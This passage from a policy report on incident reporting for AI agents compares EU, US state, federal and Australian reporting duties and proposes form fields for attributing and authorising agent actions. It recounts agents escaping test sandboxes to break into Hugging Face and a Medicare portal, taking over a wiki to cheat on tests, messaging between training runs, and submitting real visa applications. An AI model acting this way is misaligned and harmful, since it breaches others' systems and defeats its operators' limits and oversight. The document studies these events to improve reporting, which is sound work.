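The earlier events at OpenAI are harder to classify. The agents that exchanged messages between training runs in May had already got past a limit, so that event looks like a control incident rather than a near miss if it was significant, though an engineer could reasonably have thought at the time that it was not. The on-call staff who looked at the alert of 27 June let the run continue, and they would probably have ticked neither "control incident" nor "near miss" on a form that day. Staff will often recognise a near miss only after something worse has happened, so a scheme needs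 to let them add earlier events to the record of a later one.

An OECD hazard is broader than a near miss because it can be a circumstance as well as an event. A badly isolated sandbox is a hazard even before any agent has tested it. Knowing about such hazards helps a safety inspector, but they are almost impossible to count. Cyber law is inconsistent on near misses. NIS2 allows organisations to report them voluntarily, while CISA's proposed rule for CIRCIA would require reports only when actual harm has occurred.

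### Reporting duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act creates two separate duties to report AI incidents. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable ones. They must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models, and to national authorities where appropriate. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

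- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is close to the OECD's list, but with a higher threshold and without intellectual property.

The general-purpose AI code of practice sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". Companies can sign the voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act, as OpenAI did in 2025. A signatory has two days to make an initial report of a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the remaining kinds of harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Under the code, signatories should also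 report patterns connected with the incident, including any data on near misses.

The five-day limit matters most for agents, but its legal basis is uncertain because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The Commission has clarified in guidance that they are included, but Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that the guidance is not binding.

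Article 73 instead covers providers of high-risk AI systems on the EU market, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. They report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened, normally within 15 days. The limit is ten days for a death, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. This duty is one of the Act's rules on high-risk systems, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of those rules. An agent that a developer is testing for its own purposes will rarely be a high-risk system on the market, so Article 73 adds little reporting of events like the July intrusion.

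Article 55 is hardest to apply to a model that nobody outside the company can use. The Act excludes research, testing and development activity before a model goes on the market, which seems to exclude an internal research model like the one that carried out most of the activity in July. But the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its first large training run and regards later versions built on that run as the same model. If a research model and a product on sale were built on the same run, the AI Office could argue that the company's duties for the product also cover the research model. A company that trained a new model from scratch and used it only internally would have a stronger case for not reporting an incident.

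### State laws in the United States

Fischer and Presta find no US federal law that clearly requires companies to report "breakouts" (their term), so state rules matter more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

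Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents under SB 53. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or bodily injury. The second is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines using a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Behaviour in an evaluation designed to provoke such deception is exempt.

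In an SB 53 report, the developer gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. The internal-use field is one of the few designed for AI incidents that a CERT could copy unchanged. However, it does not distinguish tests from everyday work inside the company, so it would not show that the July agents were being tested.

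New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours, and Fischer and Presta describe their definitions as essentially the same as California's. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered a model that acted autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing amendments that brought it closer to the Californian law. The final version omits the trigger based on loss of control, so no company has had to apply it.

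### The White House demand

On 9 October 2026 the White House issued a demand with no such thresholds. Anthropic had just told the government about the visa applications and other past incidents, which it had discovered in late September. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had set up a few weeks earlier, responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and called notification and repair "not optional". They told Anthropic to immediately be fully open with the affected organisations and the public, and said they expected it and all other companies to cooperate with federal and state law enforcement. Curi and colleagues, who published the full statement, note that it did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be.

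The statement does not define an incident. Read literally, it would cover a fraudster who uses a chatbot to write an email as well as an agent that breaks into a power company. It also names no office to receive reports. The task force began to fill these gaps at its first formal meeting on 15 October. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, a defence under secretary, was given the job of building a reporting system for AI laboratories. The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The officials discussed no new laws or rules.

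Michael's system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. A jailbreak, in which a user tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards, is normally not a control incident because the user is directing the model. If the new system puts all of these in one category, it will repeat the problem the cyber forms already have.

*Key Practices* appeared the day after the meeting. Its last three practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The agencies also advise companies to set up a channel for outsiders to report control incidents to them. That would have helped Hugging Face, which had an intruder on its servers in mid-July and did not know which company to ask about it. But the whole document is voluntary, even though the task force had described notification as an obligation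 a week before it appeared.

The task force met again on 12 November. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) reports that officials discussed how to get critical-infrastructure providers to describe attacks without fear of legal consequences. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* instead reports that the task force urged agencies to limit the liability of AI companies that report incidents, for at least the next 12 months. Reuters' version protects the organisations that agents attack, while Emergent's protects those that run the agents. Emergent is a software vendor and dates the meeting two days too late, so Reuters is the safer source. Emergent also reports that Michael was still working on the reporting protocols with the companies, which is plausible a month into a 120-day process.

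Any promise of legal protection may also require action by Congress. The US law on sharing cyber threat information expires in December, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). That law shields companies from some lawsuits when they share such information, so if it lapsed, they would be more cautious about sharing at a time when the government is asking them to share more.

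Two bills in Congress address AI incidents indirectly, though neither would mainly set up a reporting system. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. The programme would examine, among other things, how likely a loss of control is. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced earlier that year, would protect employees who report security weaknesses in AI or breaches of the law. Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

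### Was the July intrusion reportable?

California officials decided that the July intrusion did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify EU authorities. The table shows the position under each regime.

| Regime | Recipient | Deadline | July intrusion |
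|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 and code | AI Office | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | OpenAI notified; lawyers disagree on whether it had to |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National market surveillance authority | 2 to 15 days | Almost certainly outside |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | Below the threshold, according to officials |
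| New York RAISE Act | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, from January 2027 | Not yet in force; probably below the threshold |
| Illinois SB 315 | State authorities | 72 hours, from January 2027 | Not yet in force; probably below the threshold |
| White House demand | Federal government (no office named) | Immediately | Plainly covered, but the demand came three months later |

The Californian officials' view is easy to understand for three of the four kinds of incident, because nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below a billion dollars. It is more debatable for the fourth kind, which involves deception. OpenAI's agents got around its controls, and the evaluation was designed to test hacking, so the exemption for evaluations designed to test deception may not apply. But exploiting a software flaw to reach the internet is not obviously a deceptive technique "against"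 the developer, and the state would also have had to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the threshold in any of the three state laws.

Opinions differ more on whether EU rules required a report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argue that the intrusion was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think it unclear whether OpenAI had to report, since the event arguably caused none of the listed kinds of harm. If the Commission's guidance on cybersecurity breaches is right, the case for a duty to report is fairly strong, because one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale. Had the research model acted alone, OpenAI could have relied on the exclusion for research before release. OpenAI first linked its agents to the break-in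 on 20 July, so the code's five-day reporting period would most naturally have ended on 25 July.

The AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. The outcome may clarify whether the law required a report and what a report has to contain. The AI Office could not fine developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, after the intrusion, although the duty to report had applied for a year by then.

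### Harm or loss of control as the trigger

Lawmakers have good reasons to prefer harm as the trigger for reporting. An outsider can usually check whether somebody died or a power station stopped, but needs the operator's records to check whether an agent's action was uninstructed. A company that faces a fine for failing to report needs to know when the duty applies, and "significant uninstructed actions" is a vague basis for a penalty. Harm is also rarer than uninstructed actions, so the agency receives fewer reports and can take each one seriously.

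The amount of harm depends heavily on whose systems the agent happens to reach. If OpenAI's agents had looked for their test answers on a hospital's servers and taken its records offline, their behaviour would have been much the same, but several laws could have required a report. That difference should matter to a CERT deciding whom to help first, but not to an authority trying to learn how often agents escape from tests. A harm trigger would deprive that authority of most of its evidence, because escapes would go unreported unless the agent reached something fragile.

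The companies' record of voluntary disclosure is mixed. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI then sent the notice to a general public inbox. OpenAI has apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings earlier. When Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only after a newspaper asked. But OpenAI published a detailed report on the Hugging Face intrusion and let outsiders review it, and Anthropic told the government about its own incidents before anyone required it to.

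In the Anthropic case, the model filed its first visa application in May, but the company did not discover the incidents until late September. No reporting deadline would have shortened that gap. A duty to report that starts on discovery, like California's, does nothing to make a company look for incidents. It may discourage looking, since an operator that keeps few logs will discover fewer incidents and have less to report.

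The main objection to a loss-of-control trigger is that the agency would receive more reports than it could handle. GovCIO Media's *Cyber Incident Reporting Key to Robust Federal Security Strategies* quotes Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents banks, telling a congressional hearing on an earlier cyber reporting bill that CISA was already "deluged with information that's not helpful to them". Banks have an interest in reporting less, and Hogsett was not talking about AI, but the concern is reasonable. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. If each of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had counted as a separate incident, one break-in would have produced about 700 reports.

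Counting all the agents in one evaluation as a single incident would solve part of this problem, since it would turn those 700 reports into one. METR's list of 44 documented cases also suggests that the number of serious events is manageable, although the list surely misses many that nobody has published. Near misses, however, could run to thousands, and they are useful mostly as totals, so there is little point in having an official read each one.

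GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The case for the second extension is stronger, since every event in the July intrusion happened during an evaluation. For near misses, a sensible compromise would be periodic totals with a few examples. This has some precedent. California already requires large developers to send regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU code calls for near-miss data connected with a serious incident.

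An immediate report on a single event would then be due only when an agent, without being instructed to, reached someone else's system or service without the owner's permission. This trigger requires no proof of harm and avoids most arguments about what the operator's internal rules implied. It would have covered the July intrusion and, on what is known, the Medicare breach. It would also cover the visa applications if "reached" includes using a public website in a way its owner had not agreed to. The messages between training runs in May would have gone into the totals. A serious loss of control inside a developer's own network, like the one at OpenAI on 19 July, would not require an immediate report, so an AI regulator might want an additional trigger for such events, though a CERT could manage without one.

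Companies will be more candid if a report cannot easily be used against them. GovAI proposes trying "safe harbor" arrangements that would give some legal protection to companies that report early and honestly. American aviation has long had a similar arrangement. Pilots report near misses confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them, and the aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. The protection for AI companies should be similarly narrow. It could stop a regulator from using the report itself as evidence, while leaving Hugging Face or a state attorney general free to act on what the agents did. Relief as broad as Emergent describes could also shield a company from the consequences of the break-in.

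In the Gemini case, Google had developed the model, but an outside laboratory was running the test and was therefore the operator. Under any of these triggers, a law that required only developers to report would not have covered the laboratory, which was best placed to know what the agent had been told to do.

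## Developer origin: whose agent it was

If an incident form had a single field for the attack's "source", one clerk recording the Gemini case would enter Google and another would enter the laboratory running the test. Both would be right, but a CERT could not use their answers to count how many break-ins came from developers' own tests.

Five separate fields would avoid this:

- the developer of the model
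- the model and its version
- the builder of the software around the model
- the operator
- the person or agent that set the task

One organisation often belongs in several of these fields, as OpenAI did in July, and the clerk enters its name in each. The developer can change the model. The version shows which other agents may behave the same way, and for an unreleased model the clerk has to use the developer's internal name. The surrounding software matters because it can greatly change how a model behaves, as OpenAI's tests after July showed. The operator can switch the agent off. The last field is for whoever gave the agent its task, usually a member of the operator's staff but sometimes a customer or another agent.

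OpenAI's policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* divides the parties slightly differently, into developers, inference providers, deployers and users. An inference provider hosts and runs models. The form should have a line for it next to the operator, because it can cut off a customer whom nobody else can identify or reach.

### Why one "source" field fails

The July intrusion involved two models and hundreds of agents, but the day after OpenAI came forward, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a single agent "powered by two of the company's most capable AI models". The form therefore has to allow several entries under "model", each with a note of what the agents running on it did. If it allowed only one, a clerk would probably enter GPT-5.6 Sol because people had heard of it, even though agents running on the research model carried out most of the intrusion.

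Rented models cause a different problem because the attacker and the developer are separate parties. Suppose a gang pays for access to a commercial model, connects it to one of the hacking toolkits in CISA's November alert and breaks into a water company. If the clerk names the model's developer as the source, the record will look like the one for the July intrusion, although the developer did not choose the target. If the clerk names the gang, later readers won't know that a company may have a log of the gang's requests and could close its account.

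The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, already separates the alleged developer, the deployer and the parties harmed. A case from New South Wales shows that these roles need careful definitions. A worker uploaded a state housing programme's applicant data to ChatGPT, and the leak may have affected up to 3,000 people. The database lists OpenAI and ChatGPT as both developer and deployer. The entry is defensible because OpenAI runs ChatGPT, but it leaves out the worker, who decided to upload the data.

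The table shows how the answers differ between cases. The last two rows are typical cases rather than particular events.

| Event | Developer | Operator | Who set the task | Who holds the most useful logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July intrusion | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's staff, though agents also prompted one another | OpenAI |
| Gemini hacks three companies | Google | An outside laboratory | Presumably the laboratory | Probably the laboratory |
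| A gang uses a rented model | An AI company | The gang | The gang | The AI company or the host |
| Somebody runs an agent on a downloaded model | Whoever published the model | Often unknown | Often unknown | The operator, if it kept any |

### Agents built on downloadable models

Anyone can run a downloadable model on their own machines, and the developer then has no logs of what the model did and no way to stop it. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that incident reporting should therefore extend along the whole chain of organisations that deploy a model. The paper also points out that New York's RAISE Act covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them. An agent running on a small downloaded model could fall outside such a law, however independently it acts.

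In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models, running locally, could power a worm (a program that spreads from machine to machine) that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang find this demonstration more concerning than the July intrusion. If criminals released such a worm and it ran its model on the computers it infected, each victim's machine would be running the agent, but the victim would not be its operator. Investigators might find the model's name in files on the disk within a day but never learn who released the worm.

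For these cases, the form needs a category for incidents where the operator is unknown and the developer holds no logs. Without it, a CERT could wait months for a second report that nobody can file. The version field should also show whether anyone has retrained the model since its release, because a modified copy may lack the original's safeguards. If investigators recover the model file, its digital fingerprint will identify the copy more reliably than a name.

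The developer's name is still worth recording here, even though the developer may have done nothing wrong and can do little to help. If the same downloaded model keeps turning up in incidents, CERTs can test their defences against it, and the developer can take the pattern into account before its next release.

### The Australian Medicare portal

An affected organisation sees traffic and damage on its own systems, but the operator or developer holds the logs containing the agent's instructions and written reasoning. This information gap was widest in Australia, because the affected agency had not noticed the intrusion.

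Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) has the fullest timeline, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, as its task required. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a Medicare statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. It exploited a weakness in the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. It also read some of the server's internal files and settings. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records, other personal information or credentials.

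OpenAI discovered the episode while reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented it by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, at an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and first saw the message on the afternoon of 11 September. They then investigated the weakness and confirmed it on 15 September.

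The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived, according to the released documents. These are better evidence than the earlier report by Jones (2026), in *Rogue OpenAI agent targeted Australian government site*, that the prime minister's office knew by 15 September. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, according to the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Until officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI that day, the government was not confident that it knew what the agent had been doing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

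Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government and called the way it did so unacceptable. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, considered the information "not particularly sensitive" and was more worried that nobody had asked the agent to break in. Four days later, OpenAI explained in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it had wanted to give the agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete.

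Albanese's complaints seem justified. An operator that knows its agent has been inside a government server can say so in two sentences on the first day and send the details later. But the government was also responsible for some of the delay. The email described a "security vulnerability", and the cybersecurity team first checked that the weakness existed, as it would for any such tip. However, the email also said that an OpenAI model had already used the weakness. A form with separate fields for the operator and for whether an intrusion had already happened would have made staff more likely to treat the report as an incident.

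The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, likewise judged the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that Australia's incident processes, which work well for malicious cyber activity, were not designed to identify novel incidents of this kind. Because officials were unsure how novel the incident was, they did not consider its wider implications early on.

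Two smaller confusions would have been easy to prevent. When Albanese announced the breach, he said he assumed that the agent had been looking into medicine spending for commercial reasons. OpenAI says the access happened during internal training and evaluation. With a field for who set the task and why, he would not have had to guess. The other confusion was about the date. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News dated the intrusion to 18 July, while EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Albanese dated it to 18 June. July appears to be an error, and 18 and 19 June are the same moment in different time zones. A form for incidents that cross borders should record times in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

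### Notifying another country

OpenAI had to work out for itself whom to tell in a foreign government, and it chose badly. The Australian Signals Directorate, whose cyber security centre does the work of a national CERT, would have been a better choice. The directorate heard from Services Australia on 15 September, five days after the email.

A developer should report an incident to the CERT in its own country and to the CERT in the affected country, and both CERTs should use the same case number. The home CERT should pass the report to the affected country's CERT, as CERTs already do with warnings, because a developer whose agents reach systems in a dozen countries cannot be relied on to find the right contact in each. The developer should also report directly because a government might be slow to tell another country about an embarrassing mistake by one of its most valuable companies.

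Australia has not yet decided what to require. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents that AI agents cause, with fixed deadlines. The Albanese government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this created no new duty and set no start date.

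### Paired reports and a shared case number

A complete record of an agent incident needs two reports. The affected organisation describes what the agent accessed and when, what damage it did, and what traces it left, such as network addresses and stolen credentials. The operator identifies the agent and model, and describes the task, the safeguards in place and the agent's log of its actions. If the developer is a separate company, it may need to add a short statement about the model.

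The first CERT to receive either report would open a case and issue its number. If the operator reports first, as in Australia, the CERT contacts the affected organisation and gives it the number. If the affected organisation reports first, as Hugging Face might have done in July, the case has only one report until the CERT finds the matching one. Network addresses and stolen credentials are the best clues for matching reports, and in July each company held one of the two.

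Each report should also record whether its matching report has been received, is awaited or is not expected. "Not expected" would suit a downloaded model with no known operator. CERTs could later use the matched and unmatched reports to estimate how many incidents nobody had reported.

One case will often involve several affected organisations, as it did in July. In Australia, OpenAI's first email concerned only the Medicare portal. By early October the company had counted four government systems, and it then reported a sixth government site, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). If each site had a separate, unlinked record, a CERT might conclude that six agents had attacked Australia, or that the attacks had continued into October. With a shared case number, staff could add each site to the original case.

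### How certain the attribution is

A name entered in the first hours may be a guess, so each origin field needs a confidence level beside it. A CERT may be sure of the model and have no idea of the operator, which is why one level for the whole record is too crude. Four levels would probably be enough:

| Level | Evidence | Example from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | None that points to a particular party | The operator, on 16 July |
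| Suspected | Indirect signs, or the agent's own statements | Hugging Face's guess that somebody had broken a commercial model's safeguards |
| Probable | Technical evidence from one side | The OpenAI server address in Hugging Face's records |
| Confirmed | The party's acknowledgement, supported by matching records from both sides | OpenAI as operator, once the two companies had compared their evidence |

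The CERT should classify an agent's origin as no more than "suspected" if the only evidence is the agent's own account. Whoever runs an agent can tell it to use any name, and since July criminals have had an obvious reason to make an attack look like a developer's test that got out of control. A company's acknowledgement that the agent was its own is much stronger evidence, even without corroboration, because a company has little to gain by falsely confessing to a break-in. The CERT should still check the acknowledgement against the affected organisation's logs.

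A CERT can also ask developers whether the agent was theirs. Only a few companies develop the most capable models, and each can search its own records for a particular server or credential. In October, Anthropic told the Australian parliamentary committee on AI that it had reviewed its transcripts and found no unauthorised interactions with the government's systems. Such a review cannot rule out agents whose activity the company never logged. Searches can also be expensive. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI puts the cost of reviewing its agents' activity at more than half a million dollars a day, and few smaller operators could pay for a similar review.

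The scheme also needs a rule for revising attributions. The CERT should be able to change any origin field, even after the case has closed, and should keep the old answer with its date. It should review every attribution below "confirmed" at fixed intervals, perhaps after 30 and 90 days. When a name changes, it should tell everyone who received the earlier version. Official totals should use the latest answer.

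The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents misidentifies a victim in its entry of 31 July, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026). The entry's AI-written summary names Modal, rather than Modal's customer, as a victim of the agents. The OECD warns that the monitor's content does not represent its official views, but anyone counting affected companies from the entry would still count Modal instead of its customer.

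### Penalising the companies that disclose

Developers can reasonably complain that a company will suffer for reporting its own agent. OpenAI told Services Australia about an intrusion that no Australian agency had detected and that the government might otherwise never have discovered. Two weeks later, the prime minister announced an inquiry that would consider criminal charges.

OpenAI had handled an earlier episode more quietly. Satter reported for Reuters on 5 September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it to cheat during tests. OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it to themselves. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters report. Together, the two cases give developers some reason to delay disclosure and see whether a journalist finds out.

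Totals by company name would strengthen this incentive, because a developer that searched its old runs thoroughly would look more dangerous in any ranking than one that did not.

Role codes would let the CERT keep the names to itself and publish figures by category, such as "developer running its own model" or "customer running a rented model". The role is enough for most purposes. For example, an authority that wants to know how often agents escape from developers' tests does not need to know which developers were responsible. But so few companies train models of this kind that readers will often guess the name from the details. The codes would also prevent customers and outside researchers from seeing that a company has had repeated incidents, so a CERT should be able to publish the name when the attribution is confirmed and the incident is serious.

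Protected disclosure deals with the legal risk, and Australia's 2024 cyber security legislation is a precedent. According to Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 28, 2024-25*, one bill set up a "limited use obligation", which restricts the sharing of information that businesses give to the National Cyber Security Coordinator after an incident. A companion bill did the same for information given to the Australian Signals Directorate. The aim was to make businesses more confident about reporting. A government could give similar protection to an operator's report about its own agent, though it would have to decide whether a company that caused an incident deserves the same treatment as one that suffered it.

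Such protection would not have stopped Albanese from criticising OpenAI in public, and bad publicity may worry a company more than a regulator does. It also does nothing to make a reluctant operator look for incidents. Matias and Zhang think the RAISE Act gives some organisations a reason to avoid reporting, and they suggest building systems that reduce the burden of reporting.

Naming an operator also need not accuse it of anything. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US computer crime law requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Their further claim that no clear responsible party can be identified when AI systems act by themselves seems too strong, because the operator is now known in both the July intrusion and the Medicare breach. A prosecutor would lack evidence that anyone at either operator intended the break-in. A reporting form can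 also separate operating an agent from intending harm by stating that its origin fields record roles and not blame.

### Wrong names and confidential ones

A wrong early attribution can also do harm, because a company that a CERT falsely links to an attack may lose customers before anyone corrects the record. Hugging Face's first guesses in July show how easily investigators can be mistaken. The confidence levels partly address this risk, but the CERT should also share any name rated below "probable" only with its own staff and the people handling the incident. They can still ask the suspected operator in private, which does little harm if the suspicion is wrong.

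That arrangement depends on people respecting the labels. A journalist who obtains a record marked "suspected" may report it without that word. Cautious clerks may enter "unknown" whenever they have any doubt, and the CERT would then lose the leads it most needs in the first few days. Training would reduce this but probably not end it.

The developer's identity may also be confidential. A company may not want competitors to learn that an unreleased model exists, and a bank may have promised not to reveal whose model it uses. The CERT could store the names and versions in a restricted part of the record and give each model a permanent code for use elsewhere. Analysts could then see that the same model was involved in four incidents without knowing which model it was.

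Restricted records can become public. In the Medicare case, a journalist obtained OpenAI's email, and the responsible minister released the government's correspondence after a senator asked for it. A CERT that promises secrecy should therefore explain which laws could force it to hand over the names. It will also have to share the names with some foreign CERTs to match reports across borders. A developer may trust its own government with the name of an unreleased model but not every other government whose systems its agents might reach.

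## Authorization: who permitted or directed the action

Once a CERT knows who was running an agent, it still has to record whether anyone permitted the agent's actions. Incident reports usually use the word "unauthorised" for this, but it has more than one meaning. The four cases in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) involved "unauthorized access" to outside systems, meaning that the systems' owners had not agreed to it. In August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported "unsanctioned" actions by an Anthropic model. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this meant that the model had gone beyond the intended scope of AISI's own test. The first term refers to permission from the target's owner and the second to permission from the agent's operator,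 but neither shows whether a hostile outsider was directing the agent.

A form should therefore ask three questions:

- Did the operator permit the action?
- Did the owner of the target permit it?
- Did an adversary direct the agent, either by running it or by hijacking it?

The clerk can answer each question "yes", "no" or "undetermined". The answers apply to a particular action, because an agent can take hundreds of permitted steps before a forbidden one. If the agent reached several owners' systems, as in July, the clerk must answer the second question for each owner.

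The first question is about permission because operators spell out very little of what their agents do. Someone who tells an agent to book a flight has plainly permitted it to open a particular airline's website, even without directing it to. That visit is strictly an uninstructed action, so a form that covered only instructions would flag much ordinary work. An uninstructed action becomes a control incident only if it is significant and breaches the operator's limits.

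| Operator permitted it? | Owner permitted it? | Adversary directed it? | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Sanctioned security test, or ordinary use |
| Yes | No | No | Operator's error or overreach, such as a test aimed at the wrong company |
| Yes | No | Yes | Criminal use, in which the adversary is the operator |
| No | No | Yes | Hijacked agent that breaks into a system |
| No | No | No | Uninstructed action against somebody's system, as in July |
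| No | Yes | No | Uninstructed action that only the operator had ruled out, such as an unapproved purchase from a willing shop |
| No | Yes | Yes | Hijacked agent that misuses an open service, such as one tricked into buying gift cards |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably a mistake on the form |

The operator's permission distinguishes criminal use from hijacking. A gang that uses its own agent for a break-in has permitted the action, but a company whose agent is hijacked by an outsider has not. Criminal use here includes spying by state hackers. If the clerk answers yes to all three questions, they have probably mistaken a hired tester for an adversary, and the web form could automatically ask them to check those answers.

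A server log rarely shows which row applies. Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes intruders using AI toolkits of the kind made for penetration testing. The same commands from the same toolkit may be part of a sanctioned test or a crime, depending on whether the system's owner agreed.

### Three cases

| Case | Operator permitted it? | Owner permitted it? | Adversary directed it? |
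|---|---|---|---|
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | No | No | No |
| Automated attack reported by Google | Yes | No | Yes |
| Data breach reported in Spain | Undetermined | No | Undetermined |

Submitting the visa applications was an uninstructed action. Anthropic had assigned its model to fill in a practice copy of the form, and that task did not include permission to submit anything on the live site. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website among the things its models should not have done. Anthropic made that judgement after the event, so the test's original instructions would be better evidence. Nothing suggests that an adversary was involved.

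Whether the owner gave permission is less clear, because the State Department's form was open to anyone. "No" is the better answer, with a note that access was open. The department provides the form for people who want a visa, and making it public does not give a company permission to submit test entries.

The White House statement that Curi and colleagues published used the phrase "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" for all the incidents Anthropic had just disclosed. "Unauthorized" fits the visa applications, but "fraudulent" normally implies that somebody meant to deceive, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic did.

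Google Threat Intelligence Group reported its case on 16 November in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that Google's analysts believe AI ran the attack with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion. The hackers' system linked several agents to analyze newly published security updates, identify the flaws they fixed and exploit those flaws automatically.

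This should be classified as an instructed action, even though nobody was at the keyboard. People had built the system to break into other people's computers and had left it running. One of its configuration files contained instructions for the human user on where to enter access keys for "auto-exploitation", which is good evidence that a person had directed the attacks in advance. Data on the hackers' server suggested that the targets were French websites in media, entertainment and education. Even if the system chose each target itself, its operators had permitted it to attack.

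Google did not name a group or a state, and its attribution to Russian speakers rests on comments in the code. The operator's identity is therefore unknown, although the answers on authorisation are fairly certain. In the Medicare breach, by contrast, the Australian government knew who the operator was from the start but not what the agent had been doing.

The Spanish case has the least evidence. On 14 September Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, announced its first report of a personal data breach attributed to an AI agent. *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque* says the agent used a well-known language model, which it does not name. The agent looked for weaknesses and logged in. It then found a flaw in the application, changed personal data and accessed invoices.

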